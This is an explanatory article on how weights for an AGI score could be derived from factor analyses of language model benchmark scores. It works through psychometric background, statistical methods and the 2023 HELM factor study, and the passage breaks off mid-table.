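# Deriving capability weights from factor analyses of language model benchmark results

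## Why an AGI score needs weights and where they can come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities match a person's in both breadth and strength, though people disagree about what exactly would qualify. One way to measure this is to test a system on several abilities separately and combine the results into a single score. Whoever builds the score has to choose weights, which set how much each ability counts.

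The choice of weights can change a model's total score considerably. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of mathematics tests and 10% on a set of memory tests. Its total is 50% if the two abilities count equally, 70% if mathematics counts three times as much as memory, and 30% if memory counts three times as much as mathematics. Weights can also change which of two models ranks higher. A second model that scores 45% on both abilities totals 45% under any weights, so it trails the first model when the abilities count equally but beats it when memory counts triple. Similarly, a model that scores 100% on every ability totals 100% under any weights, and no other model can reach that total as long as every ability counts for something. Weights therefore don't affect whether a system has reached the top of the scale, but they largely determine how far from the top a system with uneven abilities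 appears to be.

One option is to report no total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten mental faculties and compares a system with a sample of human adults on each. This mostly moves the problem of combining scores from the total to the individual faculties, since each faculty score still has to combine several tasks, and the paper leaves open how to do that. The rule for combining scores is also open to dispute. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because, whatever the weights, high scores on some abilities can hide near-total failure on another.

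Deriving weights from data starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and in HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When researchers run many models on the same benchmarks, they get a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a matrix of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Each row shows one model's strengths and weaknesses. Comparing the columns shows whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another. Machine-derived weights, meaning weights computed from how scores vary across AI models, are based on this comparison.

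### What psychologists found in human test scores

Psychologists have compared columns in this way for more than a century, with people in the rows. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relation, and at 0 they have no linear relation. In Spearman's table, classics and French unsurprisingly correlated at 0.83, but classics and music also correlated at 0.63. The weakest correlation, between music and telling pitches apart, was 0.40.

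Psychologists say a battery has a positive manifold when all its tests correlate positively with one another. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that researchers have consistently replicated Spearman's finding of this pattern. Their main evidence is the work of John Carroll, an American psychologist who reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations in every one, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence across two meta-analyses, reports that archived correlation tables from hundreds of intelligence tests often contain low, zero and even negative entries. The two accounts are compatible only if "positive" describes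 each table as a whole rather than every entry in it.

Spearman's explanation was a general factor, which he labelled *g*. A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from correlations among test scores. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor, and a factor is general if every test in the battery loads positively on it. In human samples, *g* accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance, a measure of how widely scores spread. The rest comes from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of single tests and measurement error. Deary and colleagues treat *g* as a solid statistical finding whose cause nobody yet knows.

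*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes the psychologist Arthur Jensen's view that nobody could find *g* by studying one person, however thoroughly, because it appears only in the variation between people. Similarly, a factor analysis of AI models describes how the models differ, and an ability on which they all score the same does not show up in it. A person's rank on *g* also depends rather little on which tests the psychologist picked, because when a large sample of people takes two different and varied batteries, the two general factors correlate highly. That is an empirical result about people, and we can't assume it holds for language models without checking.

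The variance outside *g* has a structure of its own. Tests with similar content correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest, which points to group factors such as memory or speed. Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory arranges all of this in three levels:

- At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or reading comprehension.
- In the middle are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and visual processing. These typically correlate with one another at about 0.60 to 0.65.
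- At the top is *g*.

CHC theory merges Carroll's hierarchy with an older theory by John Horn and Raymond Cattell. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* traces the merger to consultations, at first accidental, between Carroll, Horn and the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests. Carroll and Horn never agreed about the top level, *g*, which Carroll accepted and Horn rejected. The middle level has kept growing. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, counts eight broad abilities in Carroll's 1993 version and 16 in a later update, while Gignac and Szodorai count 17 in the 2018 edition. Anyone who borrows the CHC abilities therefore has to choose a version.

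### The AGI score of October 2025

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned CHC into a scoring scheme for machines. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They reason that because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, its parts should be drawn from the best-supported account of human abilities, which they consider to be CHC. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who first combined Carroll's and Horn's work, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

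The scheme has ten abilities. Three concern memory (working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval) and two concern the senses (visual and auditory processing). The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total, divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics has 2% each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Long-term memory retrieval has 6% for fluency (producing ideas and words quickly) and 4% for not making things up. An evaluator uses the best tests available at the time to judge how well a system can do the tasks under each heading, then adds up the points. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

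Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally "to prioritize breadth" and to cover the major areas of cognition. This fits the definition. If AGI means versatility, a system should not score highly by being superhuman at one thing, and under this scheme even the best mathematician in the world would earn at most 10 points for mathematics. They call the weights one of many possible configurations, accept that other schemes could be reasonable, and warn that the total could mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

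### Categories and weights are separate choices

The score takes its categories from CHC, with some editing, but not its equal 10% weights. The theory does not state that the broad abilities matter equally, and the human data behind it show that they load on *g* to different degrees, with fluid reasoning typically high and processing speed lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, makes the same distinction. Psychologists did not develop CHC to reach a verdict about AI, and adapting the tests, weighting them and deciding what counts as passing are later, discretionary choices that need disclosure.

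*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) keeps essentially the same ten categories but weights them unequally. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and reading and writing 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. The weights combine human *g* loadings with judgements about which abilities the others depend on. Reynolds calls them illustrative and wants laboratories to report the equal-weight score alongside the weighted one, but argues that equal weighting is a substantive claim too. Under equal weights, a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, even though a system must retain information to keep learning and doesn't need to be fast.

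That is a fair complaint about treating speed and storage alike, but the proposed weights only partly answer it. They cut speed from 10% to 6% but also cut storage from 10% to 7%, so a model with no long-term storage would lose fewer points than under the scheme Reynolds criticises. An ability can be indispensable without loading heavily on *g*. Weights taken from loadings favour abilities that load heavily, and a further argument is needed to show that an AGI score should do the same.

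The choice of categories and the choice of weights are separate, but they interact: when every category counts the same, the list of categories fixes the weights. CHC's 2018 edition split long-term storage and retrieval, previously one broad ability, into two. Hendrycks and colleagues also count two, so long-term memory makes up 20% of their score. If they combined the two, there would be nine abilities, and long-term memory would count for about 11%. Leaving an ability out gives it a weight of zero. The AGI score does this with touch and bodily movement, which CHC includes, on the ground that it measures minds and not sensors or limbs. Equal weights are therefore less neutral than they sound, because they depend on a decision about what counts as one ability.

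### Whose variation should decide

CHC also came out of factor analysis, not just psychologists' intuition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of more than a century of such analyses, all on people. The dispute is therefore partly about whether differences among people or differences among AI models should determine the weights.

Factor analyses of people and of models may well give different lists of abilities, because people differ in their genes, health and schooling, while models differ in size, design and training data. Test scores that rise and fall together across people might not do so across models, and two abilities that are separate in people might be a single ability in models. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from a human list, think that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems and that those systems probably have cognitive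 processes humans lack.

The alternative is to derive the weights from the AI systems' own scores. An analyst would look for factors in a large score matrix, treat them as the categories and compute the weights from them. This method is attractive because calculation replaces at least some of the discretion, and the resulting categories describe the systems under test. Ilić and Gignac make the related argument that a reliable general factor across language models would justify calculating one overall performance score for them, much as *g* does for IQ.

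But deriving weights from factor analysis raises difficulties that the 10% scheme does not have. Somebody still has to choose the models and the benchmarks, and an ability cannot show up as a factor if no benchmark tests it. Gignac and Szodorai point this out about an early study of language models, which found no factor for memory span, perhaps because none of its benchmarks measured anything like it. Factor analysis also cannot give weight to an ability on which all the models score the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on long-term memory storage, so the ability would get no weight in a matrix of models like these, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

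Weights based on factor loadings would not necessarily reflect how important each ability is. A high loading shows only that a benchmark separates models along the same dimension as the other benchmarks do. A factor computed from models alone also has no human reference point, because it places models only relative to one another. To mark where a well-educated adult would fall, researchers would have to give people the same tests and show that the tests relate to the ability in the same way for people and models.

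No full definition of AGI found so far both takes its categories and weights from machine data and sets a human-level mark. The closest is Gignac and Szodorai's proposal to define AGI as the shared variance in AI systems' performance, which appears as positive correlations across a diverse range of tasks. They reject the common definition of AGI as human-level AI. General factors appear among people at every level of ability, and in dogs, deer and orangutans, so they argue that AGI should also appear across the whole range of AI performance. A group of quite weak models could then exhibit AGI if their scores on different tasks were positively correlated. This use of "general" is coherent, but the definition includes no weights or threshold, and it describes something different from what the 0–100% score measures.

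Researchers have published factor analyses of language models that could be used to derive weights, although they did not design them as AGI scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two of these analyses. One, on 29 models, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The other found a factor that loads heavily on every benchmark, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. An AGI score based on the first analysis would start with three categories to weigh, while one based on the second would have a single dominant dimension and much less to weigh.

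## How a table of scores becomes a set of weights

To turn a table of benchmark scores into weights, an analyst standardises the scores, computes the correlations between benchmarks, chooses a number of factors, extracts and rotates them, and calculates each model's score on each factor. Most of these steps involve a choice, and different choices can give very different weights for the same table.

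In a hypothetical battery of three tests, A and B measure knowledge and C measures planning. Across a large group of models, A and B correlate at 0.9, but each correlates with C at only 0.5.

### From scores to correlations

Benchmarks differ in their units and in how widely models' scores spread. Analysts therefore standardise each benchmark's column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A model with a standardised score of 0 is average on that benchmark, and a model with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

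Without standardising, the weights depend on the units. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods from chemistry, notes that rescaling a variable leaves a principal component analysis of correlations unchanged but can alter an analysis of covariances, which keep the original units. If the three tests start with equal spread, doubling the spread of C without standardising would raise its weight in the first principal component (explained below) from 28% to 58% and lower the other two weights from 36% to 21% each.

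But standardising also changes what the weights mean. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on A and B and only 5 on C. Giving the three standardised scores equal weight makes one percentage point on C count as much as four on A or B, so the weights on the original percentages are 17/17/67%. A standardised total also depends on the other models in the table, so a model's total falls when stronger models are added. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has neither property, because it adds up points on a fixed scale.

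The analyst then correlates every pair of columns. Twelve benchmarks give 66 correlations, and 44 give 946. The loadings depend only on these correlations, so anything that changes the correlations can change the factors. For example, multiple-choice scores have a ceiling at 100% and a floor near the guessing rate, which makes the relations between tests nonlinear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that correcting for this on 19 reasoning tasks replaced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance, with two large ones that explained 41% and 37%.

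### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. Larger weights would always produce more variance, so the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component. The next component has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. Since each standardised test has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues for three tests add up to 3.

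In the example, the first component is 0.62A + 0.62B + 0.48C. Its eigenvalue is 2.29, or 76% of the total variance. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of the three gives weights of 36% for A, 36% for B and 28% for C.

Factor analysis starts from the assumption that tests correlate because they depend on a few common factors, and that each test also has a part of its own. In symbols:

- Principal component analysis: x = Wc
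- Factor analysis: x = Λf + ε

In both equations, x is the list of one model's standardised scores. In the first, c holds the model's scores on the components and W holds the weights. If the analyst keeps every component, the components reproduce x exactly. In the second, f holds the model's scores on a smaller number of factors, Λ holds the loadings, and ε is the part of each test score that the factors don't explain.

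Analysts usually assume that the ε parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. Any correlation between two tests must then come from the factors, and with a single factor it equals the product of the two tests' loadings. So the product of A's and B's loadings must be 0.9, and the product of either one with C's loading must be 0.5. The only positive solution is 0.95 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.53 for C.

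Squaring a loading gives the test's communality, which is the share of its variance that the factor explains. This is 90% for A and B, and 28% for C. The rest, 10% for A and B and 72% for C, is unique variance. With more tests there is usually no exact solution, so the analyst needs an approximation. In principal axis factoring, one common method, software estimates the communalities, computes loadings from them, updates the communalities and repeats until the estimates barely change.

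Only the factor model separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes principal component analysis as equivalent to a factor model with ε set to zero. The first component correlates at 0.94 with tests A and B and at 0.73 with test C. If it were a common factor, A and C would correlate at about 0.68, but they correlate at 0.5. The component correlates more strongly with C than the factor does because it also captures variance that C shares with no other test.

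A common argument for factor analysis is that it leaves out the quirks of individual tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose principal axis factoring for this reason when analysing a matrix of 60 models and 44 benchmarks. When they also tried principal component analysis, models' scores on corresponding dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 between the two methods. Factor analysis is not always better, though. Kasper and Ünlü (2013), in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, found that principal component analysis did surprisingly well on simulated educational test data.

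Another problem for an AGI score is that factor analysis treats random error and badly worded questions the same way as real ability that only one test measures. All of these count as unique variance, and they can't be separated when each model has only one score per test. The 72% of C's variance that the factor leaves out could be noise, or it could be planning ability that has little to do with knowledge.

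### How many factors to keep

The oldest common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above one, since it captures more variance than a single test. The eigenvalues in the example are 2.29, 0.61 and 0.10, so the rule keeps only the first component.

In real data, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above one even when no factor is behind them. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* gives this as the reason the eigenvalue rule regularly keeps too many factors. The problem is worst when a matrix has few models and many benchmarks. In purely random data with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues exceed one and the largest exceeds three. Maimon and colleagues, whose matrix has that shape, settled on eight factors using the eigenvalue rule and a requirement to explain 85% of the variance. They did check nearby solutions, and found that with six or seven factors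 some of the eight merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten the extra factors were redundant.

Parallel analysis compares each factor with what chance would produce. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or the 95th percentile, of those in the same position in the random tables. When *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applied this to 4,395 models and 19 tasks, five factors passed. With so many models, the largest random eigenvalue is only about 1.13, so parallel analysis is barely stricter in this case than keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

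Other methods, such as the Hull method, compare solutions with different numbers of factors. The Hull method weighs how well each solution fits against the number of quantities it estimates, and selects the solution after which adding factors improves the fit little. Its result can disagree with those of the older rules. In *Psychometric validation of the Loyola Generativity Scale in Chilean teachers*, four eigenvalues exceeded one, the fourth only barely, and the Hull method kept three factors. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter's Internal-External Scale*, parallel analysis suggested two factors and the Hull method suggested one.

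In the comparison data method, the analyst simulates data with one factor, then two, then three, each time matching the real correlations as closely as possible. The analyst stops when adding another factor no longer brings the simulated eigenvalues closer to the real ones. *The comparison data forest* (Goretzko and Ruscio, 2023) tested this method and a machine-learning variant on simulated data with a known number of factors. The two methods agreed in 82% of cases, and when they agreed they were right 97% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the smallest simulated samples had 250 cases, far more than the 60 models in some language model studies.

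Adding one test to the example shows how the rules can go wrong. Suppose a second planning test, D, correlates at 0.9 with C and at 0.5 with A and B. The four tests now form a knowledge pair and a planning pair. Their eigenvalues are 2.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the eigenvalue rule and parallel analysis of these eigenvalues both keep only one factor. The scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues and looks for a sharp drop, suggests two.

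Two factors are the better choice here because one factor cannot produce these correlations. With a single factor, the A–B correlation times the C–D correlation would equal the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, since both are the product of the same four loadings. Here the first product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No rule for choosing the number of factors is reliable enough to use alone. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommend combining theory, parallel analysis and the scree test, and reporting the result of every method tried. The choice matters for an AGI score because each factor becomes one category.

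### Rotation

With two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine the loadings. The analyst can rotate the factors, meaning replace them with new combinations of themselves, and the new loadings reproduce the correlations just as well as the old ones. Four tests are too few to fully determine two factors, so we assume that the two tests in each pair have equal loadings. The table gives each test's loadings on factor 1 and factor 2 in three equally accurate solutions for the four-test battery.

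| Solution | Knowledge tests A and B | Planning tests C and D | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.84 and 0.45 | 0.84 and −0.45 | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.91 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.91 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.95 and 0 | 0 and 0.95 | 0.56 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor, on which every test loads at 0.84, and a smaller factor that contrasts knowledge with planning. Orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. Varimax, the best-known orthogonal method, pushes each loading towards either a large value or zero, which here produces a knowledge factor and a planning factor. Because these factors cannot correlate, each test must still load at 0.28 on the other pair's factor to account for the 0.5 correlations between the pairs. Oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate, so each test can load only on its own pair's factor.

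Two researchers could therefore analyse the same scores and reach different results, one reporting a dominant general factor and the other two separate abilities. The choice depends on which description is more useful or more plausible. Oblique rotation is often more natural when abilities tend to be correlated, as broad human abilities are.

All this applies to exploratory factor analysis, in which every test may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests load on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero and checks whether the resulting model fits the correlations. This removes the freedom to rotate the factors, but it leaves the choice of categories to the researcher.

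### Second-order and bifactor models

Two kinds of factor model include both a general factor and narrower group factors. In a second-order model, tests load on group factors such as knowledge and planning, and the group factors load on the general factor. The general factor affects a test only through its group factor. In a bifactor model, each test loads directly on the general factor and on one group factor. The factors are normally uncorrelated, so each group factor represents what its tests share beyond the general factor.

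If the two pairs in the four-test battery depend equally on the general factor, every test has a general loading of 0.71 and a group loading of 0.63. The general factor contributes 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, to every correlation. Within a pair, the group factor adds 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.4, which brings the correlation to 0.9.

The two kinds of model are equivalent in this symmetrical case but not in general. A second-order model gives all the tests in a group the same ratio of general to group loading, here 0.71 to 0.63, while a bifactor model lets the ratio differ from test to test. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* describes the second-order model as a more constrained version of the bifactor model.

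*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports the result in its title for more than 90% of its comparisons on human test batteries. The bifactor model's extra freedom helps explain this result, and it also makes a better fit weak evidence that abilities are organised as the model describes. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) preferred a bifactor model for language model benchmarks, but they warn that such models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data and that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

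### What fit measures can show

Researchers judge a factor model by comparing the correlations it implies with the observed ones. Two measures are especially common:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which all the tests are uncorrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. By convention, 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 is excellent.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, which are the number of observed correlations minus the number of quantities the model estimates from them. Lower is better, with 0.10 acceptable and 0.06 excellent.

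In the three-test example, the one-factor model estimates three loadings from three correlations, which leaves no degrees of freedom. The model fits perfectly, but it would also fit perfectly if A and B correlated at 0.8 or 0.6. A one-factor model can only fail with four or more tests, as it does when D is added.

A factor model can also fit well by one measure and poorly by the other. Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model had a typical RMSEA of 0.05, which is excellent, but a typical CFI of 0.80, which is below the acceptable level. They argue that the conventional cutoffs come from studies with 200 to 500 cases and fewer than 30 variables, and do not carry over to an analysis of about 4,000 language models. So they also tested how well each factor model predicted answers that had not been used to fit it.

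As another check, they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark and refit the factor models. The more flexible models could still fit well, so good fit alone does not show that the groupings are meaningful. Fit measures also cannot be used to choose between rotations, since all rotations of a solution fit equally well.

### From loadings to a total

Loadings are not yet weights. To give each model a score on a factor, the analyst needs a formula that combines its test results, and there are several. Andersson and Yang-Wallentin (2020), in *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression*, compare four, including these three:

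- Add up the standardised scores of the tests that load on the factor, ignoring the size of the loadings.
- Weight each test by its loading, which gives 39/39/22% in the three-test example.
- Use the regression method, which gives the closest linear estimate of the factor.

With one factor, the regression method weights each test in proportion to its loading divided by its unique variance. A and B each get 0.95/0.10, or about 9.5, and C gets 0.53/0.72, or about 0.73. As shares of the total, the weights are 48%, 48% and 4%. Bartlett's method, another widely used formula, gives the same shares when there is only one factor.

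C's loading is more than half as large as A's, but its weight is only one-thirteenth as large. The formula estimates the factor, and C adds almost no information about it once A and B are known. In this example, C gets so little weight because the battery contains two knowledge tests that nearly duplicate each other. If those two tests correlated at 0.8, C would get 8% of the weight, and if they correlated at 0.5 like the other pairs, it would get 33%.

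The table compares the totals of two example models under five sets of weights. Model P has standardised scores of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C, so it is strong on knowledge and weak on planning. Model Q scores 0 on A and B and 1 on C.

| Weights | A / B / C | Model P | Model Q | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 36 / 36 / 28% | 0.44 | 0.28 | P |
| Factor loadings | 39 / 39 / 22% | 0.57 | 0.22 | P |
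| Factor score (regression method) | 48 / 48 / 4% | 0.93 | 0.04 | P |
| Equal per test | 33 / 33 / 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| Equal per category | 25 / 25 / 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | Q |

All five sets of weights use the same scores and correlations. "The weights from factor analysis" could mean the second or third row, and people sometimes use the phrase loosely for the first. Depending on which row is meant, planning counts for 28%, 22% or 4%. A proposal for machine-derived weights therefore has to specify its formula as well as its data.

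Factor scores are only estimates, even with a fixed formula. Andersson and Yang-Wallentin explain that infinitely many sets of factor scores are consistent with the same loadings, because there are more unknowns than tests. The uncertainty is small when tests load strongly, as in the three-test example, where the regression score correlates with the factor at 0.97. Scores on factors defined by a few weak loadings are much less certain. Kasper and Ünlü also found in simulations that a skewed distribution of ability clearly distorted the distribution of estimated scores, though it had little effect on the number of factors or the loadings. Benchmarks on which most models score near the top could cause similar distortion.

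### Combining several factors

A solution with several factors gives each model several scores but no total. Factor analysis does not provide a rule for combining them, so the analyst has to supply one.

One option is to weight each component or factor by the share of variance it explains. *Chapter 6 Weights*, a guide to building composite indices, describes this practice as reducing subjective bias. But these shares depend on rotation. In the four-test battery, the two factors explain 78% and 22% of the shared variance before rotation and 50% each after varimax rotation, although the scores, correlations and fit are unchanged.

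The mathematics also does not determine the sign of an unrotated component. If the analyst keeps two components in the three-test example, the second contrasts planning with knowledge, and either one can count as positive. Weighting the two components by their variance gives total weights of 30/30/40% if planning is positive and 43/43/15% if knowledge is. Someone has to decide that a higher score on planning is good, which is obvious here but much less so for a component that mixes a dozen benchmarks.

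Another option is to use only the general factor from a second-order or bifactor model. This yields a single total but gives no credit for what the group factors measure separately. If a language model improved only in the part of planning unrelated to knowledge, its total would still rise a little, because the planning tests help to estimate the general factor, but the formula would treat the improvement as noise.

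The simplest rule is to average the factors. Maimon and colleagues do this to get one number per model, so each of their eight factors has a weight of 12.5%. One is a broad language-understanding factor with nine benchmarks loading at 0.78 or more. Another, which they label social and ethical judgement, has no loading above 0.38, and models that score high on it tend to do worse on BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult and varied tasks. Both factors get the same weight, so averaging has the same weakness here as it does in the AGI score, which weights its ten categories equally.

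## Studies that found several separate abilities

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models' abilities. Its scores came from HELM, a Stanford University project that runs many models on the same tasks. The researchers dropped seven of HELM's 34 tasks because results were missing, because two versions were nearly identical, or because the task had no clear link to a mental ability. They analyzed the other 27 tasks across 29 models, including GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All are long out of date, so the results describe how early models differed.

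The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and nearly all the correlations were positive. The Hull method suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues rotated obliquely and named:

- **Comprehension**, with high loadings for summarising news articles (0.91) and answering questions about books and film scripts (0.86).
- **Reasoning**, with high loadings for the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K (0.96) and for MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems (0.86).
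- **Language modelling**, with high loadings for next-token prediction, meaning how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment in ordinary text. Three tasks tested this, on tweets, international English and a large mixed collection of text, and all loaded at 0.88 or more.

Comprehension explained 33% of the variance in scores, reasoning 31% and language modelling 17%. The last two are easy to swap because the paper numbers the factors by size in its table of shares but in a different order in its table of loadings. Only four of the 27 tasks load strongly on language modelling, and four tasks make up just 15% of the total variance, so that factor cannot have explained 31%. Calculating the shares from the published loadings and factor correlations also gives them in the order listed here.

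The correlations between the factors were 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models. The 95% confidence interval for the last correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so reasoning and language modelling could be unrelated or moderately correlated.

The three-factor model also fits poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the conventional limits. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because the sample was small, so they added a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with few cases. It estimates how probable each number of factors is and assigns each task to one factor at most. The most probable number was three, and each factor contained nearly the same tasks as in the first model. The main exception was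 a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), which the Bayesian analysis did not assign to any of the three factors.

That is some reassurance about the method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, and the published factor scores depend heavily on a few of them. Two large versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's line of models trained to follow instructions, score 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, in units of roughly one standard deviation. No other model scores above 1.04. Based on the sum of squared scores, those two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.0 and accounts for 56% of the variance. The reasoning factor is therefore mostly a contrast between two models and the other 27, and it might look quite different without those two.

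### How the factors got their names

Factor analysis produces a column of loadings for each factor, and researchers have to name the factors themselves. Burnell's team first labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to test, such as "mathematical reasoning" or "domain knowledge". They then named each factor from the labels of the tasks that loaded on it. They acknowledge that such interpretations are somewhat subjective.

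The language modelling factor was straightforward to interpret, since all four tasks with that label loaded on it. The reasoning factor was harder to interpret. Its two highest loadings belong to TruthfulQA (1.03), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ (1.01), which tests for social bias. Detecting toxic comments loads at 0.83, above one of the two tests of abstract pattern-finding. The LSAT questions load at only 0.46, and two tests of deductive reasoning load at 0.40 and 0.28.

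Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out its answers to the misconception and bias questions rather than rely on stored associations, and that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning. This is plausible for those two tests but harder to extend to toxic comments. A more mundane explanation is that the factor reflects whatever the two large InstructGPT models did unusually well. OpenAI had trained them on people's preferences between answers, which may have helped with bias, misconceptions and toxicity as well as mathematics.

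The name "comprehension" is also imprecise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the tasks on this factor carried a mixture of labels, including domain knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Recalling facts from Wikipedia loads at 0.82, about as high as most of the reading tasks, so "knowledge" might have been an equally good name. Maimon and colleagues later summarised the three factors as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorisation, although the original paper has no factor called memorisation.

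The names don't affect the calculations, but they matter a great deal for an AGI score. People would probably accept a category called "reasoning" more readily than one called "bias, misconceptions, toxicity and mathematics".

### Weights from shares of explained variance

Burnell and colleagues did not propose weights, but their three factors could be weighted in proportion to the variance each explains. The three shares add up to 81%, so comprehension would get 33/81, or 41% of the total weight, reasoning 38% and language modelling 21%.

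Reasoning would therefore count for nearly twice as much as language modelling. The language modelling factor, which consists almost entirely of next-token prediction and a grammar test, would still receive a fifth of the total weight. Few definitions of AGI would give that much weight to predicting text such as tweets. The weight is this high because HELM happened to include four closely related tasks, which correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.96.

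The share of variance a factor explains depends directly on how many tasks load on it, so a factor's weight can change without any change in the models' abilities. If HELM had included a near-copy of each of the four language modelling tasks and the factors had otherwise stayed the same, the weight of language modelling would have risen from 21% to about 31%. With only two of the four tasks, it would have been about 15%.

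The shares also depend on rotation, as they did in the four-test battery. The 41/38/21% split comes from the oblique solution, and Burnell and colleagues found very similar factors with an orthogonal rotation. But an analyst could equally well rotate the same solution so that the first factor captures as much of the shared variance as possible. The published loadings and factor correlations imply that the weights would then be about 72%, 18% and 10%, and the same results would seem to describe a single dominant dimension.

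The weight on language modelling matters in practice because instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to respond to requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but at −0.50 with language modelling across the 29 models. Its correlation with comprehension, 0.23, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Burnell and colleagues consider the opposite signs logical, since instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting text and towards doing what the user asks.

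The table compares GPT-3 models with InstructGPT models listed at the same size. The first total uses the 41/21/38% weights, and the second drops language modelling and keeps the other two weights in the same ratio.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning | Total | Total without language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 | −1.23 | −1.42 |
| InstructGPT ada | −2.02 | −4.00 | −0.54 | −1.87 | −1.30 |
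| GPT-3 babbage | −1.38 | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.81 | −0.99 |
| InstructGPT babbage | −1.20 | −1.65 | −0.58 | −1.06 | −0.90 |
| GPT-3 curie | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.44 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
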